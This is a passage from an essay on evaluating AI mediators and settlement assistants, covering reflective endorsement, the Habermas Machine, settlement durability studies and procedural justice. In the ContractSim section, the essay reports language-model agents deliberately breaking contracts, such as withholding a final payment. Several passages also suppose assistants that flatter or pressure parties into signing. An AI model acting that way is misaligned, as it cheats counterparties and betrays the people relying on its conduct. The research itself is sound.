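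David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), doubted that a fully informed self could reach a coherent verdict. To compare lives properly, this self would have to know what living each one is like, but some of these experiences exclude each other. For example, nobody can fully appreciate an Amish life lived in ignorance of the alternatives while also knowing the alternatives. Connie Rosati argued in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) that someone able to absorb all that information might be so different in character that the actual person would have no reason to defer to them.

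These are strong objections to defining a person's good in terms of full information. They are weaker against the test of a settlement, which requires only the facts relevant to one decision. Ben can read the accounts and a list of alternative terms without becoming a different person. The objections become somewhat stronger when a settlement would change how someone lives. A father deciding whether to let his children move abroad would have to know what it is like to see them twice a year, and he can't learn that from a document.

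Limiting the information also has a drawback, because someone has to choose which facts Ben sees. An assistant that shows him Ana's accounts but not his own legal prospects has already influenced his answer. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) raises this problem for "AI reflectors", proposed systems that would draw out citizens' considered preferences before summarising them. The paper leaves open how such a system could prompt reflection without pushing people towards a particular view.

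### Consent that nobody gave

John Rawls defended principles of justice by arguing that people would agree to them under fair conditions. Ronald Dworkin objected in *The Original Position* (1973) that what people would agree to doesn't bind them, since a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". Suppose he would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, when he didn't know its value, and on Tuesday he found out that it was worth far more. Nobody could force him to sell it for $100 on Wednesday because he would have agreed to on Monday.

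Dworkin's imagined seller is badly informed, whereas the endorsement test imagines informed parties. But the sale would still be imaginary if the seller were better informed. Likewise, even if a model correctly predicts that Ben would approve the 70-point deal on reflection, he hasn't agreed to it, and Ana can't hold him to it.

Supporters of the test can accept all of this. They need hypothetical approval only to judge whether terms are good enough to propose, or whether an assistant did its job well, while Ben's signature makes the deal binding. This division works with a mediator or an adviser because Ben sees the terms before he signs. It is harder to keep with an AI delegate, because Ben has actually consented only to letting the delegate act for him and may never have considered the particular terms. Defending the deal by arguing that he would have approved it then relies on the kind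 of consent that Dworkin rejected. A delegate's maker can avoid most of the problem by having the client confirm any deal above a certain size.

### Wishes that adapt to poor options

Suppose Ana once badly wanted the bakery's name. For ten years Ben told her he would never give it up, and she gradually stopped caring about it. She now puts 20 points on the name, and after weeks of calm thought with every document in front of her, she would approve of losing it. All four conditions hold, but she may be endorsing the deal only because she learned long ago not to hope for a better one.

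Jon Elster called such wishes adaptive preferences in *Sour Grapes* (1983), after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes out of reach are sour. Elster objects to how the preference forms. The fox's preference changes because he can't reach the grapes, and he doesn't notice the change. Elster distinguishes this from character planning, in which a person deliberately learns to want less. One sign of an adaptive preference is that the person's ranking would reverse if the available options changed.

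An assistant can look for that sign by asking Ana to imagine that Ben had offered her the name and then to divide her points again. If the name rises from 20 points to 45, her original allocation partly reflected what she thought she could get. This check can miss some cases, because one hypothetical question may not revive a wish that someone gave up long ago. It also can't establish whether Ana is resigned or has moved on, so an assistant shouldn't override her answer on suspicion alone.

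The economist Amartya Sen has raised the same worry about people who come to expect little because they have long been deprived. It is most serious when the parties' own history has produced the low expectations, as in a divorce where one spouse controlled the money during the marriage. In such a case, terms that an outsider would call unjust may pass even the most careful test of endorsement. Ruling out those terms also requires a standard of justice.

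### Reflection has no fixed end

Ana might approve of the deal after two weeks, regret it after six months when the instalments are hard to meet, and be glad of it after five years. *Constructive Alignment* makes the choice of date explicit by judging an outcome from the person's preferences at the time of evaluation, written θ_T, and calls the result "horizon-relative". On this account, we can't say whether Ana would endorse the deal without specifying a date.

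The order in which Ben considers the material can matter as much as the date. He may see the settlement as a matter of money if he reads the accounts first, or of recognition if he starts with old photographs of the opening day. There may be no right order, and he may not have had a complete set of preferences before he reflected. According to *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), preferences in new situations form through reflection, and consumer research has found that people state more stable preferences when researchers prompt them to weigh trade-offs.

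That finding supports a practical reply, which is that an assistant's evaluators can fix the date in advance, choose one that fits the dispute, and give more credit to approval that stays the same when the questions are asked in a different order. If Ben approves whichever documents he reads first, neither answer deserves much weight, and evaluators can conclude this without knowing where his reflection would finally end. Stability alone isn't enough, because an assistant could ask leading questions that produce the same answer every time.

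### Approval before and after signing

Actual later approval is what Ben says about the deal when someone asks him, say, three months later. It is good evidence, since by then he knows how the terms have worked, but it isn't the same as endorsement on reflection. He may be pleased because the bakery had a lucky summer, or he may have resigned himself to a bad deal because he can't get out of it. His approval also comes too late to improve the draft he signed.

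Predicted approval is an assistant's estimate, based on Ben's interview, of what he would say about a draft he hasn't read. The assistant can compare thousands of drafts this way, but its estimate can be wrong, and Ben may have no way to notice. Predictions about groups can also be systematically biased. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026), groups of language models replayed human discussions and overstated how much the people agreed.

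An assistant can also get actual approval before signing. It can show Ben the accounts and some alternatives, give him two weeks to himself, and then ask whether he still wants the deal. His answer is his own judgment rather than a forecast of it, although it can't take account of what happens later. It makes sense to use predictions to find and improve drafts, and the party's own considered answer to decide whether to accept them. Comparing the predictions with later approval over many cases can then show how accurate they were.

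*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes a project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders that separated prediction from decision in this way. AI and human experts helped produce joint statements, but all participants voted on every statement at the end. They rated their agreement on a five-point scale and ranked the statements, and no AI took part in the count. The organisers reasoned that errors or bias in the earlier steps could otherwise undermine the claim that the statements were common ground.

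### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine is the best-known AI mediator that researchers have scored by participants' endorsement. It drafts joint statements on political questions rather than settlements. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom.

Groups of about five people spent roughly 15 minutes on each question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The procedure had three stages:

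1. **Generate.** Each person privately wrote an opinion, 65 words long on average. A language model used the opinions to draft 16 candidate group statements.
2. **Rank.** A second model predicted how each person would rank the 16 candidates, and the program held a simulated election with those predicted rankings. By repeating the process, it produced several winning statements. The participants then rated and ranked these themselves.
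3. **Revise.** Each person privately criticised the group's favourite. The machine drafted new statements in the light of the criticisms, the participants ranked those too, and finally each chose between the original favourite and the revised one.

The machine used predicted approval to narrow the options and actual approval to pick the winner. In a comparison of versions of the system with parts removed, the simulated election contributed most to the high endorsement, according to the team's follow-up paper.

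The election would be much less useful to Ana and Ben. It compares drafts in pairs, and with two voters every vote ends 2–0 or 1–1. It could discard a draft that both partners rank below another, but it could not choose between the 130-point deal, which Ben prefers, and the 120-point deal, which Ana prefers. An election can also pick a group statement that one member still opposes, but a settlement needs both signatures.

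Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators by recruiting 75 groups of six and randomly choosing one member of each to mediate. The mediators received training and could earn a bonus for each statement their group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%, a modest lead over amateurs, and the experiment left out the critique stage. The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words to the humans' 105, and participants tended to rate longer statements higher. The machine's lead in endorsement remained after a statistical correction for length.

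The critique stage is the most useful one for designers of settlement assistants. In three groups of experiments, participants chose the revised statement over the original 64% to 68% of the time. To test whether they preferred it only because they had put work into it, Tessler and colleagues had another 245 people write critiques and then rank some statements that used the critiques and some that ignored them. The statements that used them still ranked higher. Ben could use a critique to point out that the draft leaves out who founded the bakery.

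People's own views also changed. Group agreement, which Tessler and colleagues measured as the gap between the shares of members on each side of a question, rose by about eight percentage points. In one set of groups, the proportion that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Another 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator, and their agreement did not change. In the mediated groups, views moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority, although the revised statements gave minorities slightly more weight than their share of the group. A virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, representative of the UK population, produced similar results.

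The experiments only partly met the four conditions, so they tested a weak form of endorsement. Participants worked in private, which spared them some social pressure, and they had several statements to choose from. But nobody checked the facts in their opinions or gave them expert evidence, and they rated the statements within minutes of reading them. Nothing in their lives depended on the result. The endorsement question was whether they personally agreed with the statement, so a high score is closer to acceptance than to approval on reflection. Tessler and colleagues add that some people may have endorsed a statement they didn't fully agree with because they thought the process was fair.

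### Critics and successors

Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* objects that the designers built the machine to move people towards agreement and then treated agreement as success. This is only partly right, because the designers trained it to win endorsement, and the narrowing of divisions was a separate result. But they scored it on much the same measure they trained it on, so the high endorsement can't show whether endorsement was the right goal. An assistant that learned to win approval by flattering people would also score well.

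The political theorist Nicolás Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the machine takes people's preferences as given. He thinks deliberation should help people work out what their preferences ought to be by exchanging reasons in public. In the machine's procedure, participants write alone and never answer one another. The eight-point shift shows that opinions changed, but not that they changed for good reasons.

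Palomo Hernández also objects that the procedure can't end with the finding that the parties' positions are irreconcilable. This objection is more serious for settlements. If every draft leaves Ana with less than the 35 points she expects from court, the right result is no deal, but an assistant that always returns its most popular draft can't produce that result. A test of endorsement should therefore let the parties reject every option, and should not count that as a failure when no acceptable deal exists.

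In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, Volpe questions the nature of a machine-generated agreement and how relying on one would affect people's practical autonomy. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) concludes from this debate that endorsement alone is an insufficient measure, and that participants must also be able to trace how a system has represented their contributions and to contest and change that representation. Ben might approve a draft without knowing that the assistant had recorded his interest in the name as a wish to own the trademark. If he could see that entry, he could correct it before it shaped the next draft.

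The machine's makers, Tessler, Evans and colleagues, accept several of these limits in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026). They think it unlikely that any model will ever predict people's preferences perfectly, and warn that its predictions may be worse for people who write in non-standard English. They suggest showing participants the predictions so that they can correct them, and they treat the machine's output as a proposal that people may approve, change or reject. They also expect that seeking endorsement in large groups could produce short, bland statements. Settlements can have the same problem. Ana and Ben would both endorse a clause promising to "cooperate in good faith over the handover", but it would not decide who gets the keys in June.

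*Habermolt* (2026) instead gives the work of deliberating to AI representatives, on the grounds that an AI mediator can handle thousands of opinions but participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. This would save Ben several evenings, but it would also remove the critique stage, in which he reads a draft himself and notices what is missing. If his representative did not already have information about the founding, its approval of the draft would be no more informed than his points were.

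## Judging a settlement by whether it lasts

We only learn whether Ben approves of the settlement if he tells us, but whether it lasts depends on what he and Ana do. An assistant that flattered them both into signing can't change whether Ana's March payment reaches Ben's account.

Judging a settlement by whether it lasts also takes account of facts that nobody had at signing. An evaluator testing whether Ben endorses the settlement can show him the bakery's accounts for last year but not for next year. If the terms hold through a wet summer and the opening of a new café across the street, they have passed a test that reflection could not have replaced.

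Durability matters most to people who have to keep dealing with each other. Separated parents get little from a custody agreement they liked in June if they are back in court in September. Ana and Ben are parting, but because the buyout is in instalments, they will have to deal with each other until the last payment. The bakery's staff and landlord also rely on the terms, although nobody will ask them whether they endorse the deal.

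The standard also gives developers better incentives. A company that earns its fee when the payments arrive rather than when the parties sign has a good reason to make its assistant ask whether Ana can afford 3,000 a month.

### What counts as lasting

Researchers measure durability in at least four ways, and the same settlement can do well on one and badly on another.

Compliance means that the parties do what the terms require, fully or in part. It depends on how much the terms require. It is hard to catch anyone breaking a promise to "cooperate in good faith", so a company could raise its assistant's compliance rate by having it draft vague or undemanding terms.

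Returns to court are easy to count because courts keep records, but the count can miss settlements that have failed. If Ana stops paying, Ben may still not go back to court because he can't afford a lawyer.

Parties renegotiate when they agree to change the terms. If Ana and Ben lower the instalments while roadworks keep customers away, the original terms have not lasted, but the partners have handled a problem without a judge. Counting every change as a failure would penalise them for it.

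Conflict can resume even when both sides keep to the terms. Ana might pay on the first of every month while Ben tells the regulars that she stole his bakery. Someone who checked only her bank statements would see no problem with the settlement.

### Small claims in Maine

The best-known evidence that mediated settlements last comes from small claims courts in Maine, where volunteers began mediating in 1977. McEwen and Maiman (1981), in *Small Claims Mediation in Maine*, compared three courts that offered mediation with three that didn't. People were much more likely to comply with a mediated agreement than with a judge's ruling.

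McEwen and Maiman looked for the reasons in a second article. *Mediation in Small Claims Court* (1984) analysed 316 disputes over sums of up to $800 in which the defendant ended up owing something. Interviewers spoke to the parties four to eight weeks after the case and, if the defendant had not yet paid in full, tried to reach the plaintiff again six to eighteen months after it.

| How the case ended | Cases | Paid in full | Paid nothing |
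|---|---|---|---|
| Mediated settlement | 114 | 80.7% | 7.0% |
| Settlement without a mediator | 29 | 48.3% | 13.8% |
| Judgment after failed mediation | 36 | 61.1% | 25.0% |
| Judgment without mediation | 137 | 44.5% | 35.0% |

These figures come mostly from plaintiffs, so even this measure of durability depends partly on what people report. But the reports are at least about whether money arrived, and when the researchers had answers from both sides, 91% of them matched.

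McEwen and Maiman think the difference comes from consent. A defendant who could have refused the terms feels some responsibility for them, whereas a judge imposes an order. However, the defendants who settled without a mediator had also consented, and fewer than half of them paid in full. That group had only 29 cases, but this suggests that mediation adds something beyond the parties' agreement.

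Mediated settlements averaged 55% of the plaintiff's claim, compared with 80% for judgments. People pay smaller debts more readily, which may partly explain why a larger share of defendants paid in full after mediation. Multiplying each average by the share who paid in full gives about 44% of the claim for mediation and 36% for judgment. This estimate is crude because it ignores partial payments, but mediation probably gave plaintiffs a much smaller financial advantage than the compliance rates suggest.

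Mediated settlements were also more likely to specify how the defendant would pay. Nearly all defendants who agreed to pay on the spot did so. In 14 cases the plaintiff also took on a duty, such as repairing the faulty swimming pool in dispute, and all 14 defendants paid in full. Among settlements reached by consent, only 31% of those with instalments had been paid in full by the last interview, compared with 87% of those without. Some instalments were not yet due, which makes the gap look larger than it was. McEwen and Maiman suspect that a real difference remains, because instalments depend on the defendant's goodwill, memory and solvency months after the hearing.

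The courts did not assign cases at random, so people who were willing to pay might have been more likely to mediate. Some judges sent cases to mediation without asking the parties, which allows a partial check. Defendants in those cases paid in full 78% of the time, close to the 82% for cases in which the parties chose to mediate. Mediation also had an advantage over judgment for businesses and individuals separately, although businesses paid more often than individuals after both mediation and judgment.

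Neil Vidmar, who had studied small claims in Ontario, was not convinced. He argued that a defendant who accepts that he owes $200 of a $500 claim, which he called admitted liability, is both easier to settle with and more likely to pay the $200. In *Assessing the Effects of Case Characteristics and Settlement Forum on Dispute Outcomes*, he reanalysed his Ontario cases and found that admitted liability predicted their outcomes better than mediation did. McEwen and Maiman (1986), in *Relative Significance of Disputing Forum and Dispute Characteristics for Outcome and Compliance*, then reanalysed some of his data alongside new cases from Maine and concluded that mediation was still the stronger predictor of both outcome and compliance. Wissler (1995) tested the rival explanations in four courts around Boston and also attributed the differences to the process.

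Mediation probably improves compliance, then, but by less than the raw difference between 81% and 45%. There is little other evidence. Department of Justice Canada's *The Effectiveness of Using Mediation in Selected Civil Law Disputes*, which pooled earlier research, found only five studies of how far people thought the other side had complied and one of long-term satisfaction. Both results favoured mediation, with average effect sizes of 0.16 and 0.15.

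### Good agreements and later trouble

Pruitt and colleagues (1993), in *Long-Term Success in Mediation*, found that how well a settlement dealt with the parties' immediate problems was unrelated to whether they later complied with it, got on better or avoided new problems. They recorded and coded 73 community mediation sessions, then interviewed the disputants straight afterwards and again four to eight months later. Settlements with clear and feasible terms did no better than others on these measures.

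How the respondents (the people complained about) viewed the session was a better guide. If they thought that the mediation had been fair and that all the problems had come out, complainants later reported more success of all three kinds. Ben's wish to be acknowledged as founder had not come out when he signed. On this evidence, that omission counts against the settlement more than his 80 points count in its favor.

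The finding about feasibility doesn't mean that Ana can safely promise money she won't have. Mediators may have stopped the parties from agreeing to impossible terms, leaving few such terms to study. With 73 sessions, Pruitt and colleagues could also have missed modest effects. And a respondent who thinks the session fair may simply be easier to get along with.

Custody disputes show why evaluators should count renegotiation separately. Emery and colleagues (2001), in *Child Custody Mediation and Litigation*, followed up families twelve years after a random draw assigned them to try mediation or go through the usual legal process. Because assignment was random, most of the doubts about the Maine results don't apply here, although the groups were small (52 parents in mediation and 48 in the other group).

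Over the twelve years, parents in the mediation group changed their agreements 1.4 times on average, compared with 0.3 times in the other group. Mediation therefore did worse if a lasting settlement is one that stays the same, but parents in the mediation group who lived apart from their children saw them more often. Of these parents, 30% saw their children at least weekly, compared with 9% in the other group, and 15% had seen them once or not at all in the past year, compared with 39%. The greater contact did not bring more conflict between the parents.

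A child needs different arrangements at four and at fourteen, so an agreement that never changes may have stopped suiting the child years ago. Emery and colleagues think most of the changes reflected cooperation and flexibility. Counting only changes to the agreement would have led to the wrong conclusion about which group was coping better.

Continuing contact also had drawbacks. In *Coparenting conflict, nonacceptance, and depression among divorced adults*, a later analysis of the same families, Sbarra and Emery found that parents who had mediated reported more difficulty accepting the end of the marriage. Satisfaction also fell over the years in both groups, though fathers who had mediated remained much happier with the result than fathers who had not.

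### Ceasefires reached under pressure

Researchers who study war have a clearer measure of failure, because fighting resumes when a settlement fails. They can also study cases in which a mediator had enough power to push the parties into signing.

In *Agreement without Peace*, Beardsley (2008) studied international crises from 1918 to 2001 and argued that mediation has opposite effects in the short and long run. A mediator helps the sides find terms both accept, partly by adding incentives of its own, such as aid or threats. Those incentives disappear as the mediator's influence fades and the sides' demands change, which can leave an agreement less durable than one the sides would have reached alone. In a later book, Beardsley describes warring parties who formally agree to concessions they cannot support in the long term.

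Werner and Yuen (2005), in *Making and Keeping Peace*, compared two explanations of why ceasefires hold. One is enforcement, through monitoring, rewards and penalties that make it less attractive to resume fighting. The other is the terms. If one side believes it would get a better deal by fighting on, the ceasefire is precarious however well outsiders monitor it. Werner and Yuen accept that enforcement helps but think the right terms may matter more. Ceasefires that followed outside pressure were significantly more likely to fail. Ceasefires lasted longer after wars in which the battles had consistently gone the same way, presumably because both sides then had a similar idea of what more fighting would bring.

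The same reasoning applies to a party's reservation value. Suppose the assistant warns Ana so insistently about legal costs that she values going to court at 35 points, and a lawyer later tells her it was worth 60. Her 50-point settlement now looks like a mistake, and she has a reason to look for a way out. The comparison has limits, since a court can hold Ana to a settlement she has signed but can't do the same to two armies. Still, Ben would have to pay a lawyer to get a court order, and the order wouldn't put money in Ana's account.

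The Maine results suggest that the harm comes from pressure to accept a settlement rather than pressure to negotiate. Judges there pushed people into mediation, and those people later paid about as often as volunteers did, whereas the failed ceasefires followed pressure to accept terms. An assistant could reasonably require both partners to answer its questions before it drafts anything, but reminding Ana every few hours that only her signature is missing would pressure her to accept.

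Agreements made under pressure can still last. In *Third-Party Pressure for Peace*, Pechenkina (2020) compared types of outside pressure on ceasefires that began between 1914 and 2001. Diplomatic pressure was associated with breakdown, economic pressure made no difference in the long run, and military pressure was associated with longer peace. Outsiders choose which wars to get involved in, so the ceasefires they pressure may differ from the rest, but the results held when Pechenkina compared only similar ceasefires. If enough force can keep the peace, a long peace is weak evidence that either side finds the terms acceptable.

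### Counting the disputes that never settle

Assistants, like outside powers, can get easier or harder disputes, and they can also decide which ones to settle. Suppose two assistants each mediate 100 similar disputes. Assistant A settles 50, and 45 of those settlements hold. Assistant B settles 80, and 64 hold.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Disputes received | 100 | 100 |
| Settled | 50 | 80 |
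| Still holding | 45 | 64 |
| Share of settlements that hold | 90% | 80% |
| Share of all disputes with a lasting settlement | 45% | 64% |

A has the higher durability rate, but B leaves 19 more disputes resolved. B could get the lower rate without doing anything worse than A if it settled the same 50 disputes equally well and also settled another 30 that A gave up on. In that case, 19 of the extra 30 settlements held, or 63%, which lowers B's average even though all 19 disputes would otherwise have gone unsettled.

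A company that advertised the 90% figure could raise it by having A abandon every dispute that looked difficult. Dividing by all the disputes received removes that incentive. For a fair comparison, the two assistants must also receive similar disputes, preferably by random assignment.

B has more failures as well, 16 to A's 5, and a broken settlement can be worse than none. Ana might give up other premises because she expects to keep the shop, then lose it when she can't pay. Count a lasting settlement as 1, no settlement as 0 and a broken one as a loss of *c*. B does better overall as long as

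*64 − 16c > 45 − 5c*

which is true when *c* is below about 1.7. For an unpaid bill of $300, a failed settlement costs the plaintiff some months of waiting, and B is clearly the better choice. When a failed settlement could put someone in danger, as in a separation from a violent partner, A's caution may be worth more than B's extra agreements.

The Maine results still hold after this correction. In the sample, 150 of the cases in which the defendant ended up owing money had gone to mediation. Of these, 114 settled and 36 went on to a judge. Counting all 150 as mediated, whether or not they settled, 76% of the defendants paid in full, compared with 44.5% of those who went straight to a judge. The gap is a little smaller than for the successful mediations alone, but it clearly wasn't just the result of mediators settling with people who would have paid anyway.

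### Terms that last for bad reasons

Judging settlements by whether they last means counting every lasting one as a success, even if a party thinks it unfair. McEwen and Maiman asked defendants whether they thought the outcome was fair. Among those who had settled by consent, 83% of those who called the terms fair had paid in full, as had 75% of those who called them unfair. Full payment is therefore weak evidence that the debtor approves of the terms.

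Exhaustion explains some of these agreements. One plaintiff who had accepted a settlement they considered unfair told the interviewers, "By then I was worn down; I was tired of it." Another party had a plane to catch. People who settle because they are tired of the dispute are unlikely to reopen it, so their settlements may last a long time.

Poverty can have the same effect, as when Ben puts up with late payments because he can't afford to sue. A parent who is afraid of a former partner may also follow a custody agreement exactly. Under the research plan *Efficacy of family mediation and the role of family violence*, interviewers ask parents six months after mediation about their current care arrangements and whether they have felt intimidated or fearful in the former partner's presence. Without the second question, a frightened parent and a contented one could give the same answers.

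Good terms can also fail. Suppose Ana agrees to payments she can easily manage, and four months later the council closes the street to replace a sewer. She misses two payments, so the settlement counts as broken, though the assistant that proposed it may have done nothing wrong. Another assistant may have proposed reckless terms that lasted only because the person's business happened to boom.

Luck of this kind mostly averages out over hundreds of settlements, but not in a single one, and waiting to see whether hundreds last takes time. The custody study took twelve years to produce its results, and developers now replace their models every few months. Evaluators therefore have good reason to estimate how likely the terms are to last when the parties sign them.

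### ContractSim and the chance of keeping the terms

Most tests of AI negotiators, including AgenticPay and TERMS-Bench, stop when the parties agree. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) introduces ContractSim, a benchmark that continues after the agreement. A customer with $200 and a caterer negotiate in ordinary language over weekly prices, deliveries and payments for pizza, pasta and soup, then carry out the contract over eleven simulated weeks. In the harder versions, ingredient prices jump, stock spoils and suppliers deliver less than ordered. The caterer starts with $20 or $40 and can run out of cash, as Ana can.

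To score a contract, a language model first translates it into fixed quantities, dates and payments. A program then calculates the satisfaction probability, written P_sat:

*P_sat = the probability that the parties keep every term to the end, if each complies for as long as the other does*

The program estimates how often events would prevent two parties from keeping the contract, assuming that both intend to honour it and plan well. P_sat therefore measures whether people can keep the terms, not whether they will choose to.

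Three models, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, negotiated with each other 162 times and agreed 159 times. The average P_sat was 90.0%, and 77.4% of the contracts reached the benchmark's standard of at least 95%. For the overall average to be 90%, the 36 or so contracts below the standard must have had an average P_sat between 56% and 73%. A client whose agent signed one of those would be taking a considerable risk, even with an honest partner.

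A contract that the parties can keep may still be a bad one. About 15% of the contracts left at least one side worse off, on average, than no deal would have. The worst results came when prices and supplies were most uncertain. In one such version, only three of the nine pairings of models produced contracts that benefited both sides. The agents rarely added clauses for things going wrong, such as a smaller payment after a short delivery, unless their instructions encouraged it. When they did add such clauses, P_sat hardly improved.

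Sajja and colleagues tested actual compliance separately. They gave the models 180 ready-made contracts to carry out with a programmed partner that complied unless the model broke the contract first. The models broke the contract in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate when it played the customer, typically receiving all the food and then withholding the last payment. Based on the models' written reasoning, the researchers classified about 94% of the customers' breaches and 56% of the caterers' breaches as deliberate.

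The models broke contracts with easier terms (a P_sat of 95%) about as often as contracts with harder ones (a P_sat of 55%). One of the ready-made contracts illustrates a possible reason. The customer pays $130 of the $180 price by week 3, when the caterer has made only one of five deliveries. Paying early gives the caterer cash for ingredients, which makes the terms easier to keep, but it also means the caterer loses only the remaining $50 by walking away from the other four deliveries.

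The breach rates are closer to a worst case than a forecast, because the researchers told the models to maximise their own gain, the game had no courts, and the parties could not renegotiate. When the researchers told the models not to break the contract first, or that they would deal with the same partner again, the rate fell to between 2.8% and 13.1%. Anyone who lets an AI delegate carry out a contract as well as sign it should give it such an instruction. A party dealing with someone else's delegate can't check whether its owner has done so, and would do better to hold back something of value until the end.

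### Ana's instalments

If the shop clears exactly 2,500 a month and Ana has no savings, the satisfaction probability of the 130-point deal is zero, but with instalments of 2,400 it is 100%.

A bakery's earnings vary from month to month, though. Suppose it clears 3,000 in a good month and 2,000 in a bad one, each equally likely, and Ana saves whatever is left over to cover later payments. The average is still 2,500.

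| Terms | Chance that Ana makes all 12 payments in the first year |
|---|---|
| 3,000 a month | 1 in 4,096 |
| 2,400 a month | 31% |
| 2,400 a month, and Ana starts with 1,000 in savings | 76% |
| 3,000 after a good month, 1,800 after a bad one | 100% |

The 2,400 instalment is risky even though it is below the average, because Ana has a one in two chance of starting with a bad month, which would leave her 400 short straight away. Savings help a good deal, but not enough to reach ContractSim's standard of 95%. The plan in the last row reaches it and costs Ben nothing on average, since 3,000 and 1,800 also average 2,400. Ben takes on some of the risk of a bad month, and in return he is much less likely to have to pursue Ana for money after she has gone bankrupt.

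An AI mediator could ask Ana for two or three years of monthly accounts and run this calculation in a second. An adviser working for Ben should ask for the same figures.

The calculation covers only Ana's ability to pay. Once she has the lease, she might decide that the last few instalments are not worth paying, as GPT-5.6 Sol did with the caterer. Ben could guard against this by transferring the lease only after the final payment, or by taking on a duty that runs alongside hers, such as training her new baker. In Maine, every defendant whose plaintiff also owed something paid in full, though there were only 14 of them.

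If payments vary with the shop's takings, Ben has to be able to see the books, and Ana gains 1,200 each time she passes off a good month as a bad one. The partners could have an accountant confirm each month's takings, or tie the payment to something Ana can't easily adjust, such as the card terminal's monthly total.

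## Judging by fair process or just terms instead

Suppose Ana pays Ben 3,000 after every good month and 1,800 after every bad one, never misses a payment, and both partners still approve of the deal three years later. Even then, some critics would ask how the assistant treated Ana and Ben while they were deciding. Others would ask whether the terms were just, including to people who had no say in them.

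### A chance to be heard

Procedural justice is the fairness of how people reach a decision, as distinct from the fairness of the decision itself. The psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker began modern research on it with a 1975 book. They distinguished process control, the opportunity to present evidence, from decision control, a say over the result, as Tom Tyler explains in *What Is Procedural Justice?* (1988). Parties to a trial have some process control but leave the decision to the judge. Thibaut and Walker found that people who could present their own case thought the procedure fairer, even when they lost.

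Thibaut and Walker assumed that people wanted process control mainly because it helped them get a better result. Allan Lind and Tyler later argued that people also value being heard as a sign of respect, and Lind, Tyler and Huo (1997) extended this account to disputes that two people handle without a third party. In a 1990 experiment, Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley had an experimenter set students a target for a task. Some students could comment before the experimenter chose the target, some only afterwards, when their comments could change nothing, and some not at all. Students who could comment beforehand thought the procedure fairest, those who could comment only afterwards thought it less fair, and those who could not comment thought it least fair.

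*Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005) reviewed evidence from lawsuits, policing and tax collection in North America, Europe and Asia, and found that people everywhere cared a great deal about process. *An integrative framework* (Brockner and Wiesenfeld, 1996) found that a fair procedure affects people's reactions more when the outcome is unfavourable.

MacCoun calls procedural fairness a double-edged sword, because an authority can use courteous treatment to get people to accept a bad result. The risk is greater with an AI mediator, which can listen to Ben for hours at almost no cost. If it thanks him for explaining how he founded the bakery but leaves the founding out of every draft, he may still rate the process highly. An evaluator would have to check whether anything he said changed the terms.

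### Transformative mediation at the US Postal Service

Robert Baruch Bush and Joseph Folger went further in *The Promise of Mediation* (1994). They argued that conflict leaves people feeling weak and absorbed in themselves, and that a mediator should help them recover from both. They use "empowerment" to mean that a party can think clearly and make decisions again, and "recognition" to mean that a party starts to see the other's point of view. If Ana said during a session that the bakery had been Ben's idea, a transformative mediator would count that as progress even if the two went to court over the lease a week later.

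Most mediators practise facilitative mediation, which aims at an agreement. Bush argues that the parties' self-determination is important but not essential to that approach, whereas it is essential to transformative mediation.

The largest trial of the transformative approach took place at the US Postal Service, whose employees made about 30,000 informal discrimination complaints a year in the early 1990s. According to *Mediation at Work* (Bingham, 2003), the service began a mediation programme called REDRESS in 1994 as part of a class-action settlement. In one case, a mail carrier complained about a supervisor who called all the carriers by number. The supervisor said he hadn't realised anyone minded and promised to stop, which ended the dispute.

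In the national programme that Bingham, Hallberlin and colleagues (2009) describe in *Dispute System Design and Justice in Employment Dispute Resolution*, employees could choose whether to mediate, but their supervisors had to attend. An outside mediator usually met them within two or three weeks, during working hours, and employees could bring a lawyer, a union representative or a friend. Between 1999 and 2006, the researchers collected 227,196 surveys from participants and their representatives at the end of sessions.

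| | Employees who complained | Supervisors |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied with the process (average) | 91.2% | 91.6% |
| Satisfied with the outcome (average) | 64.2% | 69.5% |
| Thought the other person had listened | 69.8% | 70.3% |
| Said they had accepted the other's view as legitimate | 61.9% | 70.9% |
| Said the other person had acknowledged theirs | 49.3% | 47.0% |
| Felt the mediator pressed them to settle | 15.2% | 10.1% |

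Many people evidently liked the process without liking the result. The recognition figures are more useful to a designer. About 71% of supervisors said they had acknowledged the employee's view, but only 49% of employees noticed any acknowledgement. An assistant should therefore ask Ben, not Ana, whether he has had the recognition he wants.

In 2004, 54.4% of the cases settled during mediation. Including those that settled within the next 30 days or that the employee dropped, 72.3% closed without a formal complaint. The Postal Service gave its managers targets for how many employees agreed to mediate, but not for how many settled. A settlement target would have given staff a reason to steer difficult cases away from mediation, much as judging an assistant by its durability rate gives it a reason to abandon them.

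Formal complaints fell from over 14,000 in 1997 to about 8,500 in 2003, and the decline in each district began around the time the programme started there. This is fairly good evidence that mediation reduced complaints, although the Postal Service didn't assign districts at random and Hallberlin had managed the programme she was helping to evaluate. Interviews with about 200 employees before the programme and 200 after had more mixed results. The share of ordinary employees who said supervisors dealt with conflict by yelling, arguing or intimidating people fell from 17% to 3%, but the share who mentioned firing rose from 2% to 11%.

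The approach can also weaken informed consent. Transformative mediators are not supposed to assess anyone's legal case. Bingham and colleagues defend this rule by arguing that employers win most discrimination complaints, so an honest mediator paid by the employer would keep telling employees that they would lose, and would look biased. But under this rule, an employee without a representative might settle, or refuse to, without knowing how strong the complaint was.

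### How courts thinned self-determination

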